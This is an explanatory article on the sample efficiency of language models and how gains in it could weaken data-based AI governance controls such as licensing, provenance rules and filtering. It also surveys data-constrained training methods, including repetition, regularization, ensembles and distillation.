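# Sample efficiency and the controls on AI that depend on training data

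## Training data and the controls placed on it

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how well an AI system performs for a given amount of training data. If two systems have the same abilities, the one that needed less data is more efficient. Sample efficiency matters for AI policy because some attempts to steer AI development rely on data controls, which are rules, contracts or practices that govern what data developers train on. For example, owners license their text and images to developers or refuse to, laws require developers to disclose their sources, and developers remove dangerous or private material before training.

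Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) argue in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* that good public text is finite, so governments that control access to it could slow a growth in AI capabilities that might otherwise outpace society's ability to manage the risks. They acknowledge that data is hard to control because one developer's use of a text leaves it intact for the next, and copying costs almost nothing. A dataset can also travel on a hard drive, while the computing power for a large model fills a data center that outsiders can see. Their argument therefore relies heavily on the scarcity of text, which depends on how models use it.

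### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule of thumb of 0.8 English words per token. Training adjusts the numbers inside the formula, called parameters, and the biggest models have more than a trillion.

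Two datasets with the same amount of text can differ by a fifth in token count, because developers can use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other tokenizers the paper compares.

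Most developers publish too little for an outsider to trace a model's development from raw text to product. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. It documents six models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters, along with their data and code.

The team first pooled web crawls with Wikipedia, scientific papers, patents and legal texts, removed duplicates, and used classifiers to grade the web text by quality. It added computer code, mathematics and text in 17 languages. It also used other models to write roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, including worked solutions to about 250 million math problems.

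In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each token in this text from the ones before it. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters so that the model would have given higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 1.8 means the model gave the right token a typical probability of about one in six. The K2 flagship processed 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage. One full pass over a dataset is an epoch, and a developer short of text can run several.

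In the next stage, which the team calls mid-training, the model was trained in the same way on about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully and with more long documents, reasoning and code. By then the model could continue almost any text, but a product has to carry out tasks.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without any text to copy, an automatic checker scores the outcome, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. The checker might compare the model's answer to an arithmetic problem with the known answer, or run a program to see whether it works. The K2 Team trained five copies of the flagship this way, in search, office work, tool use, science and instruction following, and then merged them into one model. The team finished with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. This set contained about 330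 billion tokens of demonstrations aimed at weaknesses found in testing. Other developers order the steps differently. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned first, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and did reinforcement learning last.

The demonstrations came to about 2 percent of the flagship's pretraining tokens, and reinforcement learning depends more on a supply of tasks and checkers than on text. Controls on bulk web text and on expert demonstrations would therefore affect quite different stages of training.

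### Why each new token helps less

The standard account of how much more data helps comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the loss added by training on a limited sample of text, and it shrinks as D grows. The constants A, B, a and b come from the experiments.

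The constants in the original paper were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI rebuilt 240 of the data points from a published chart and got a clearly better fit, because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values include E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With these values, the data penalty B/D^b is 0.59 at 5 billion tokens, 0.25 at 50 billion and 0.11 at 500 billion. The first 45 billion extra tokens lower the loss by 0.34, while the next 450 billion lower it by only 0.14. Halving the penalty takes between six and seven times as much data, however much a developer already has. Better sample efficiency means a smaller data penalty for the same D.

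The numbers are less certain than this arithmetic makes them look, since the standard error on B is more than half of B. *Skaling* (2026) offers a different formula which, on one collection of training runs, cut the error in extrapolating to larger datasets by more than half. The diminishing returns are more certain, since even the faulty original constants produce them. Losses can be compared only on the same text, because each data mixture has its own floor. The K2 flagship's loss averaged 0.88 near the end of its first 7 trillion tokens, far below an E of 1.82, and 0.98 after 8 trillion more on a changed mixture.

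The formula also helps explain why AI developers want so much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers make the best use of a fixed amount of computing power when they scale the model and the dataset in proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It beat Gopher, a model four times larger that was trained with the same amount of computing but on only 300 billion tokens. The result gave developers planning bigger models a reason to look for more text as well as more chips.

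### How much text there is

Epoch AI estimates that the datasets used to train language models grow by a factor of 3.7 each year. It lists 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla in 2022, 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later.

Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimate that the stock of public, human-written text good enough for training is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure allows for training on the same text several times. Their 80 percent interval for when developers will have used all of it is 2026 to 2032. Small models are cheaper to run, so some developers train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which brings the date forward. A developer that ran out of new text could still train larger models on the same dataset. The same group estimates that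 this is worth up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains level off.

Estimates of this kind have changed since 2022, when the group projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They also showed that models can train on the same text for several epochs without much harm, which raised it by another two to five times. Much of the increase came from making better use of the same web text.

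Recently disclosed training sets are well below the growth trend. According to The Decoder, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models, released in 2026, on 33 trillion tokens. That is slightly less than Qwen3 was trained on the year before. Growth of 3.7 times a year would have pushed the record past 130 trillion. Epoch AI's table lists one figure that high, 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but it gives 23 trillion for the smaller model released the same day, so the larger figure should be treated with caution. Hausenloy and colleagues also point to growing secrecy around frontier training, so published figures may not reflect what the most advanced developers do.

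On these figures, DeepSeek's training set equals a little over a tenth of the central estimate of the stock. Elon Musk's claim that AI training has exhausted all human data goes well beyond this, and OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects it. The 300 trillion excludes private text, such as instant messages. The shortage is clearer for good text than for text overall. Of the 6.75 trillion tokens of web text that the K2 Team graded, fewer than 1 trillion reached the top of its five tiers.

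### Three kinds of control

A license is an owner's consent to a use of their work, usually for money, and an owner who withholds it hopes to keep the work out of training. DeepSeek's V4 model card lists two kinds of pretraining data: public information from the internet, and licensed data for which DeepSeek works with third parties. Permission can also be free. The K2 Team, for example, drew its math problems from datasets with permissive licenses. Owners and developers are still fighting in court over when a developer needs permission.

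Provenance rules work through disclosure and tracing, and call for a record of where data came from and on what terms a developer may use it. Ettinger and colleagues published the datasets behind every stage of Olmo 3, so outsiders can trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to the text it trained on. The Decoder found that DeepSeek's V4 report names no specific datasets or license sources, so a publisher cannot learn from it whether its own work was in the training data.

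Filtering removes chosen material from a dataset before training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom. In the text it had collected itself, the company replaced personal details, mainly email addresses and phone numbers, with placeholders. It used public datasets unchanged, reasoning that their publishers had already handled personal information, so the protection for much of the training data depends on the publishers' filters. Hausenloy and colleagues would make filtering compulsory for malicious or harmful content. They argue that filters deal with dangerous abilities at their source, while limits on computing do not address what a model learns and tests come only after training.

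Developers may come to need much less data than they use now. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to a Qwen3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. However, some of its fine-tuning data was synthetic, and the token count excludes the text used to train the models that generated it. If savings on that scale are real and continue, they could affect a data owner's power to refuse its use, the value of a record of sources, and the protection that a filter gives.

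## The argument that efficient learning weakens data controls

Sample efficiency is easy to confuse with other ways of reducing the amount of training data a developer needs. A developer may reach the same result with fewer tokens because it has a better learning method, cleaner text, or a starting model that someone else has trained. A data control can fail against one of these and still work against another.

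### What sample efficiency measures

Researchers measure a gain in sample efficiency by asking how much data an older method would have needed to perform as well.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes how to calculate a data-efficiency multiplier. The researchers fix the model's size and fit a curve relating a reference method's loss to the number of training tokens. They then train with a new method and use the curve to estimate how many tokens the reference method would need to reach the same loss. They do the same for the method they want to beat. The multiplier is the ratio of the two token counts.

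A large multiplier can look tiny as a difference in loss. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, increasing the training data from 50 billion to 500 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.14, so a method that achieved the same reduction with only 50 billion tokens would have a multiplier of 10. That multiplier would apply to one baseline, one test and one amount of data, and may be quite different for others.

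Compute efficiency is a separate measure from sample efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software as more efficient when developers need less computing power to train a model to the same capability. Sample efficiency can improve without any gain in compute efficiency. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, four passes over a text can lower the loss almost as much as one pass over four times as much text. The developer then needs a quarter of the data but saves no computing power, because the model processes the same number of tokens either way. Other methods use extra computing power on each document, and the essay predicts that gains in sample efficiency will increasingly require this.

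Better data also reduces the number of tokens a model needs. A developer that removes spam and duplicate pages may reach the same loss with half as much text, without any change in how its models learn. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) contrasts the roughly 9 billion tokens behind GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with the open datasets of 2025, whose makers scraped the whole internet and trained classifiers to predict which text would improve a model.

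Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, count better data as a form of data efficiency. For data controls, it helps to distinguish better data from better training methods, because an owner can withhold the good text that better selection needs, while a better method works on whatever text a developer can get. The multiplier procedure measures only the effect of the method, because both methods train on the same samples.

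### Models that learn quickly because of earlier training

The hard case is a model that has already trained on trillions of tokens and then learns something new from a handful of examples. Such a model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested the model with no examples, one example or a few, and described these settings as offering different trade-offs between performance and sample efficiency.

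Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured what earlier training is worth. They trained some models on Python code from scratch and others on ordinary text first. Then they worked out how much more Python the models without a head start would have needed to catch up. When Python is scarce, the answer follows a simple formula:

D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the amount of Python in fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters, k is a constant, and D_T is the extra Python that the pretraining replaces. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and its pretraining replaced about 1,000 times that amount, or about 300 million characters. The pretraining text came to 24 billion characters, 80 times as much as the Python it replaced. The pretrained model is therefore about 1,000 times more data-efficient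 than one trained from scratch if only Python is counted, but far less efficient if all the training text is included.

The advantage also shrinks as the amount of Python data grows. Because the exponent on D_F is only 0.18, ten times as much Python cuts the multiplier to less than a sixth of its previous value. When Python was plentiful, pretraining even made the smallest models perform worse.

Pretraining gives a much smaller head start on other tasks. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested models the size of GPT-2 on problems involving zero, after mixing a few such problems into their training data. Language pretraining cut the number of examples they needed by 48.5 percent on average, a roughly twofold gain in sample efficiency.

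The LessWrong essay concludes that sample efficiency is poorly defined unless one states what the learner already knows. In practice, the effect of a data control depends on whether the people it is meant to stop can get the pretrained model. If anyone can download the model, someone who wants to add one skill needs only a small dataset, so a control on bulk text comes too late, though a control on the small dataset might still work. If the developer keeps the model private, a newcomer also needs the trillions of tokens used for pretraining.

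Comparisons between AI and people have the same problem. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The LessWrong essay objects that a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already had almost two decades of pretraining through the senses, and that this sensory data is plausibly as large as a frontier training set. Patel estimates the sensory data at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, and adds that blind and deaf people receive much less of it but are just as intelligent. If Patel is right, learning methods far more efficient than today's must be possible, since the brain already uses one.

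### Performance as a function of data

Tucker and colleagues wrote about machine learning in general, before language models dominated the field. They treat performance as a function of data, p = f(d), and make two assumptions. More data always improves performance, and beyond some point each additional unit improves it by less. They then model an efficient method in three ways:

- **f(d + c), with c greater than 0.** The method works like a fixed gift of extra data. They suggest this form for simulated data and for transfer learning, in which a model brings knowledge from one dataset to another task.
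- **f(a × d), with a greater than 1.** Each unit of data does the work of a units. More informative examples might have this effect.
- **f(g(d)), with g(d) greater than d.** This general form lets the size of the gain depend on how much data there is.

The effect of an efficiency gain on competition depends on whether it acts like a fixed addition of data or like a multiplier. Suppose one developer has 1 billion tokens and another has 100 billion. Adding 10 billion tokens to each gives them 11 billion and 110 billion, so the smaller developer goes from having a hundredth as much data as the larger to having a tenth. Multiplying each developer's data by ten keeps the ratio at a hundred to one.

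Two studies offer some evidence on which form applies. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared a standard pretraining recipe with more data-efficient ones and found that the fitted curves had similar exponents and floors. That implies a constant multiplier at every scale, as in f(a × d), although the paper reports that the fits are noisy. The results of Hernandez and colleagues look more like a fixed addition of data. In their formula, a hundredfold increase in Python data makes the transferred data only 2.3 times larger. A pretrained model that anyone can use would therefore help data-poor developers most, while a better pretraining method would not change the ratios between developers' effective amounts of data.

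All three forms produce the same two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less data, so more actors can do it. The performance effect is that a given amount of data yields higher performance, so actors with a lot of data also benefit. On a graph of performance against data, the access effect shifts the curve left and the performance effect shifts it up.

### Why the field may not level

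Better data efficiency could help companies with little data catch up with the leaders. It lets them reach any given level of performance more easily, and where a task has a maximum score, the leaders eventually run out of room to improve. Tucker and colleagues accept that these effects may prevail, but they give several reasons to doubt it.

A company with more customers earns more from the same improvement. If a better recommendation system raises engagement by 5 percent, the company with the most users gains the most, and it probably has the most data too. In markets where the best product takes nearly all the sales, a method that everyone shares leaves the ranking unchanged. Some products, such as self-driving cars, are worth little until they pass a performance threshold, and only the leaders might pass it after a gain in efficiency.

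The value of improving a score can keep growing as the score nears its maximum. When a system's success rate rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, the average number of tasks it completes before its first error rises from 99 to 999. So a small improvement by the leader may be worth more than a large one by a rival.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, apply the same model to computing power. They imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to a better capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the large investor's lead to shrink mainly in tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99 percent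 in the early 2000s.

This reasoning assumes that everyone has the same methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If data-rich companies find efficient methods and keep them secret, they benefit from the performance effect without creating an access effect for outsiders. Publishing a trained model has the opposite result, because outsiders gain its abilities without needing the data or the method.

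Wider access affects safety as well as competition. Tucker and colleagues note that more malicious actors will gain any given capability, such as faking a video from a few images, but so will more defenders. In cybersecurity, a tool that finds software flaws can help an attacker exploit them or a company fix them. The net effect on misuse depends on which side benefits more and how quickly defenders adopt the tools.

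### What the next token is worth

Tucker and colleagues also ask how efficiency changes the marginal value of data, meaning the value of a little more of it. If efficiency acts like a fixed amount of extra data, it moves each developer further along a curve of diminishing returns, so the next token is worth less. If efficiency instead multiplies the data a developer has, they say the next token is worth more because of the chain rule, but their assumptions do not guarantee this.

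The chain rule gives the slope of f(a × d) as a × f′(a × d), where f′ is the slope of the original curve. The a in front raises the value of the next token, which now does the work of a tokens. But the slope comes from further along the curve, at a × d instead of d, where the curve may be much flatter. The outcome depends on how fast it flattens:

| How performance depends on data | Marginal value under f(a × d) | Example with a = 10 |
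|---|---|---|
| Performance grows as d^k, with k between 0 and 1 | Multiplied by a^k | 1.9 times as high if k = 0.28 |
| Performance grows as the logarithm of d | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Loss falls as d^−b | Multiplied by a^−b | 0.52 times as high if b = 0.28 |

All three curves satisfy both assumptions. In general, the next token becomes more valuable if the plot of performance against the logarithm of data gets steeper, and less valuable if it gets flatter.

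The scaling formula for language models has the form in the last row. With the exponent of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, a tenfold gain in efficiency would roughly halve the amount by which the next token reduces the loss. With the corrected exponent of 0.366, that amount would fall to 43 percent of what it was before the efficiency gain.

However, developers sell what a system can do, rather than its loss. If the share of tasks a system gets wrong falls as d^−0.28, the average number it completes between errors grows roughly as d^0.28. By that measure, the tenfold method makes the next token 1.9 times as valuable. For the same system and data, the method therefore makes the next token less valuable to an owner who cares about the error rate, but more valuable to one who cares about how long the system runs without an error.

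More efficient learning methods could raise or lower the marginal value of data, and so strengthen or weaken a data owner's bargaining position on price. Tucker and colleagues expect that a higher marginal value would make it worthwhile to pay doctors or lawyers to label data, and might encourage surveillance. A lower marginal value might discourage new collection, but companies could still become less willing to delete the data they hold, because its total value would have risen.

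### The argument in four premises

The case that efficient learning erodes data controls can be set out as follows:

1. A data control works by withholding data that a developer needs.
2. The amount of data that a given capability requires is falling.
3. Developers can find substitutes that the control does not cover.
4. Nobody adjusts the control to keep up.

If all four premises are true, the control becomes weaker. Each premise can be disputed, and a control can still work if any one of them is false.

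Some controls do not depend on limiting how much data a model gets, such as disclosure rules, which withhold no data, and filters that remove particular facts. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, observe that a model is extremely unlikely to link a person to a social security number if it never sees the two together. This also holds for an efficient learner, because nothing else in the data reveals the number. It is harder to keep out knowledge that a model can infer from the remaining data. The paper gives the example of a system that works out how to build a toy rocket by combining a basic physics textbook with a chemistry textbook.

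The main objection to the claim that data needs are falling is that developers may instead have found more and better data. Patel doubts that training has become much more efficient in recent years, and argues that progress has come mainly from widening and improving what models train on. Even if each capability does need less data, a developer that wants to stay at the frontier may need more every year, because its competitors use gains in efficiency to build more capable models. Controls on data could then still limit who can compete to develop new capabilities, even if they fail to keep existing ones scarce.

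Substitute data may not suit the task. Chatham House, a British policy institute, gives the example of a medical triage system, which needs records that resemble the patients it will serve. Records from another country would not be suitable, and even those from a hospital elsewhere in the same country might be a poor match. Substitutes are more widely available for general abilities. Patel argues that rivals can easily distill training data from the public interfaces of leading models. Hausenloy and colleagues reason that a model that lacks a capability because of regulation could not write training data that teaches it, but that an unregulated model elsewhere could.

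Regulators and owners can also tighten a control as methods improve. Hausenloy and colleagues similarly say that governments must keep lowering their thresholds for computing power as algorithms get better. Data is harder to bring back under control, though, so a stricter rule works best on data that has not yet spread. Chatham House describes "runaway datasets", which so many people have copied that nobody can recall them. Microsoft took down a public collection of millions of images of more than 100,000 people after it emerged that several surveillance technology companies had used it.

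### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose training a model to have a certain capability takes 12 trillion tokens with the usual method, and exactly 12 trillion useful tokens exist, all equally good. If a control covers 9 trillion of them, a developer excluded by the control has only the other 3 trillion, which is too few to train the capability with that method.

Then someone publishes a method with a multiplier of 4. The excluded developer can now get as much from its 3 trillion tokens as it previously could from 12 trillion, which is enough to reach the capability. A multiplier of 3.9 would not have been enough, so a control like this can seem to work well until shortly before it fails.

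A rival with access to all 12 trillion tokens can use the same method to reach a level that would previously have taken 48 trillion. In terms of the tokens the old method would have needed, its lead over the excluded developer grows from 9 trillion to 36 trillion. Its lead in loss, calculated with the corrected Chinchilla exponent, shrinks by about 40 percent because additional data helps less at that level. The control no longer denies the excluded developer the capability, but it still keeps that developer behind the rival.

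If both developers instead gained a fixed amount of data, for example by downloading a model worth 9 trillion tokens of training, the excluded one would have the equivalent of 12 trillion tokens and its rival 21 trillion. The excluded developer would again reach the capability, but the rival's advantage would drop from four times as much data to less than twice as much.

How long the control lasts depends on how fast the multiplier grows. If it doubles every year, the excluded developer reaches the level it needs in two years. At 20 percent growth a year, this takes seven and a half years. Regulators could also extend the control to all but 1 trillion tokens, so that the developer would need a multiplier of 12. With yearly doubling, the control would then last about 19 months longer.

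Whether it is enough to put developers at a disadvantage depends on the control's purpose. It may be enough for a publisher that wants to be paid, since developers will pay to escape the disadvantage. It is not enough for a government that wants to prevent anyone from building a dangerous capability, because the control has failed once an excluded developer builds it.

### The dispute over data as a policy tool

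Even without gains in efficiency, people disagree about how well governments can steer AI through data. Hausenloy and colleagues see opportunities to do so at many points, from the people who write text to the companies that train on it. In one proposal, publishers would mark dangerous material with a random string, known as a canary token, and register the string with a regulator. Developers would have to scan their training data for registered strings and drop anything that contains one. Companies that sell data would have to check who their customers are, and large developers would have to disclose their datasets to an outside evaluator.

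Gupta and colleagues argue that data is a more durable basis for regulation than model size or computing power. They cite a test of picking out objects in images, on which UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scores 81.7 and Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scores 73.4. A rule that covered only large models would miss the better system. They also point out that governments already have laws on personal information, child sexual abuse material and classified documents, and could extend them to training data.

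The image test shows that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability on a narrow task. It does not show that data made the difference, because the two models also differ in design and purpose. If a small, well-chosen dataset can make a small model dangerous, restricting bulk text will not help much, because a regulator would have to find that particular dataset. Gupta and colleagues add that users can give a model new data after training, through a prompt or a connected database, so they want rules to cover data at that stage too.

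*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for controlling chips rather than data. A cloud company can cut off a customer, regulators can count chips, and a few firms dominate key steps in making them. Published data has no comparable point of control, and copyright, contracts and criminal law only partly restrain copying, especially across borders. The paper acknowledges that owners can keep data private until they publish it. An unpublished archive or a set of expert demonstrations is therefore a better candidate for control than a web page that crawlers have already copied.

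Supporters of data controls recognize that efficient learning could weaken them. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that if models need less data, developers could assemble dangerous datasets in secret and evade many of the proposed checks. They conclude that regulators should then pay more attention to the quality and origin of data. Gupta and colleagues say they would need to revisit their analysis if models could learn general knowledge without any data. A control based on the quantity of data could fail well before that, as the fourfold gain in the illustration shows.

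Controls on computing power also weaken. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. But controls on data and on computing power need not weaken together. If developers make up for missing text by using more computing power on the text they have, as *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts, they will depend more on chips. Some of the data owners' influence would then pass to governments that control chips.

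## How much more can be learned from a fixed amount of text

Researchers can test whether a given capability needs less and less data by training a model on a small, fixed body of text with as much computing power as they like. They measure the model's loss on text it has never seen and convert that loss into a data-efficiency multiplier. Most published multipliers from such experiments are between 2 and 13. Most of the gain requires extra computation, and researchers disagree about how much of it would remain on datasets as large as those used to train commercial models.

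### Repeating the text

The simplest way to get more out of a text is to train on it again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the rule of thumb that training on the same text for about four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh text. After that, each pass adds less, eventually almost nothing.

Their formula does not cover overfitting, in which a model trained for much longer begins to memorize, so its loss on new text rises even though its loss on the training text keeps falling. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs. Its loss on new text was lowest after 16 epochs and rose for the rest of the run.

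Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and added the missing cost to the Chinchilla formula. In their simplest version, repeated tokens count as fresh ones in the data penalty, but the loss also includes an overfitting penalty:

P × R × N/U

In this formula, R is the number of extra epochs, N the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens, and P a constant fitted to the experiments. Large models trained on little text therefore overfit soonest. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing power, the best choice under the older Muennighoff formula was a model of 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs. Under Lovelace and colleagues' fuller version of their formula, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and the resulting model had a loss about 0.09 lower.

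The best number of epochs depends on whether the amount of text grows with the model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed at around 4 for web text.

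Repeating scarce text too many times can raise a model's loss as well as lengthen training. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of scarce mathematical and scientific text with ordinary web text. For a model with 520 million parameters, going through the scarce text 8 times instead of 16 lowered the loss on that kind of text by about 0.5 and halved the length of training.

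### Making memorization harder

Techniques that discourage memorization are called regularization. The most important one here is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly toward zero at every training step. A parameter then stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero, which makes it harder for the model to store the quirks of single passages.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a Stanford team limited itself to 200 million tokens of web text. It first tuned the number of epochs and the model size in the usual way and reached a loss of 3.75. Larger models did not help, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The team then found that its largest models needed about 30 times the customary weight decay. With that change, the loss kept falling as the models grew. A curve fitted to four model sizes predicts a loss of 3.43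 for an infinitely large model, and the usual recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match that. It would need 2.09 times as much to match the best model the team trained, so the result depends little on extrapolation.

Lovelace and colleagues measured the same effect in another way. When they raised weight decay to ten times the standard setting, their overfitting constant P fell by about 70 percent.

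Other changes to training make more epochs useful. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) varied the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates to its parameters. Smaller batches give noisier updates, which seem to hinder memorization. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion tokens, a batch one-eighth as large moved the best stopping point from 8 epochs to 20 and lowered the loss from 3.12 to 2.98. Min then cut the documents into new sequences at every epoch and regularized the parameters that represent individual tokens. These changes moved the best stopping point to 32 epochs, and to 240 for a model a tenth of the size.

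Chen and colleagues replaced some input tokens with random ones, reversed the order of half the passages and sometimes trained the model to predict a token further ahead. The best loss fell from 4.015 to 3.805. The four-epoch rule therefore applies to one way of training, and a developer who changes the training method can usefully repeat the data for well over four epochs.

### Averaging models and compressing the result

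Models trained on the same text from different random starting points make partly different mistakes, so averaging their predictions cancels out some of the mistakes. A group of models used this way is called an ensemble.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, worked out the effect for a simplified kind of model. For M models, the expected error of the average is:

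shared error + (individual error − shared error)/M

The part in brackets comes from random differences between models and shrinks as M grows. It is also the part that grows when training goes on too long, so ensembles can be trained for more epochs. Averaging cannot remove the shared error, which comes partly from the text that all the models have in common. In an experiment with real language models and 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, with the same amount of computation.

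The Stanford team found that an ensemble of unlimited number, with 300 million parameters in each model, would reach a loss of 3.34, compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. The models that work best in an ensemble are not the ones that perform best alone. When the team trained each model for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, so that each overfitted more, the ensemble's limit fell to 3.27. Letting both the number and the size of the models grow lowered it to 3.17.

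The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. This multiplier is the paper's headline result, but it is an extrapolation, and nobody has trained a model that achieves it. The team fitted one set of curves to how loss changes with the number of models in an ensemble, a second to how the limits of those curves change as the models get larger, and a third to how loss changes with the amount of text. The best ensemble the team trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and a multiplier of 3.75.

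Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every input. Distillation can avoid most of that by training a single model on the ensemble's output. The team had an ensemble of eight models with 300 million parameters each write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size as one member on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The best single model of this size had a loss of 3.57 and the ensemble 3.32. The distilled model reached 3.36, keeping 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of its size. The ensemble had been trained on the same 200 million tokens, so the distilled model didn't benefit from anyone else's data, whereas a developer who copies a rival's model does benefit from the rival's data.

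The same approach worked for mathematics. The team continued training Meta's Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 percent for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with another group's settings. The team counts this as a multiplier of 17.5. However, a smaller batch size alone accounted for almost 4 of the 10 percentage points that the team gained over those settings on the small dataset, so part of the multiplier comes from how poorly the settings suited the task.

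### q0 and the Slowrun benchmark

The NanoGPT Slowrun benchmark gives every entrant the same 100 million tokens of web text and sets no limit on computing power. The entrant with the lowest loss on new text wins. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes it as the extreme form of data-limited training.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, used it to test a cheaper way of building an ensemble. Their model has 1.8 billion parameters, or 18 for every token of text. The main version works in three steps:

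1. **Snapshots.** Two training runs start from different random parameters. Each has 64 cycles of two epochs. A cycle begins with large updates, which move the model away from its previous state, and ends with small ones, which let it settle. The program saves a copy at the end of each cycle, so 256 epochs in total produce 128 models.
2. **Chain distillation.** After the first eight cycles, each new snapshot also learns from the one before it. The text shows only which token came next, while the earlier snapshot's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible.
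3. **Weighting.** A separate text of about 132,000 tokens determines how much each snapshot counts in the average. The procedure often favors a weaker snapshot that corrects the errors of the others.

The benchmark's reference curve for multipliers comes from nanochat, an open-source training project. Mandal and colleagues give the multipliers for the ordinary ensemble and for both sizes of q0. Reading their other losses off the same curve shows where the gain comes from:

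| Training on 100 million tokens | Total epochs | Loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one pass | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| One model, four passes | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary ensemble of eight models | 256 | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0 without chain distillation | 256 | 3.028 | 10.8 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, larger run | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 |

One ordinary pass, without repetition or averaging, already gives a multiplier of 2.3, so the model's size, design and training settings account for part of the result. Repetition, regularization and a plain ensemble raise the multiplier to 10. The new method, q0, adds the rest, but its larger contribution is to reduce the training needed. It matched the ordinary ensemble after about 56 epochs instead of 256.

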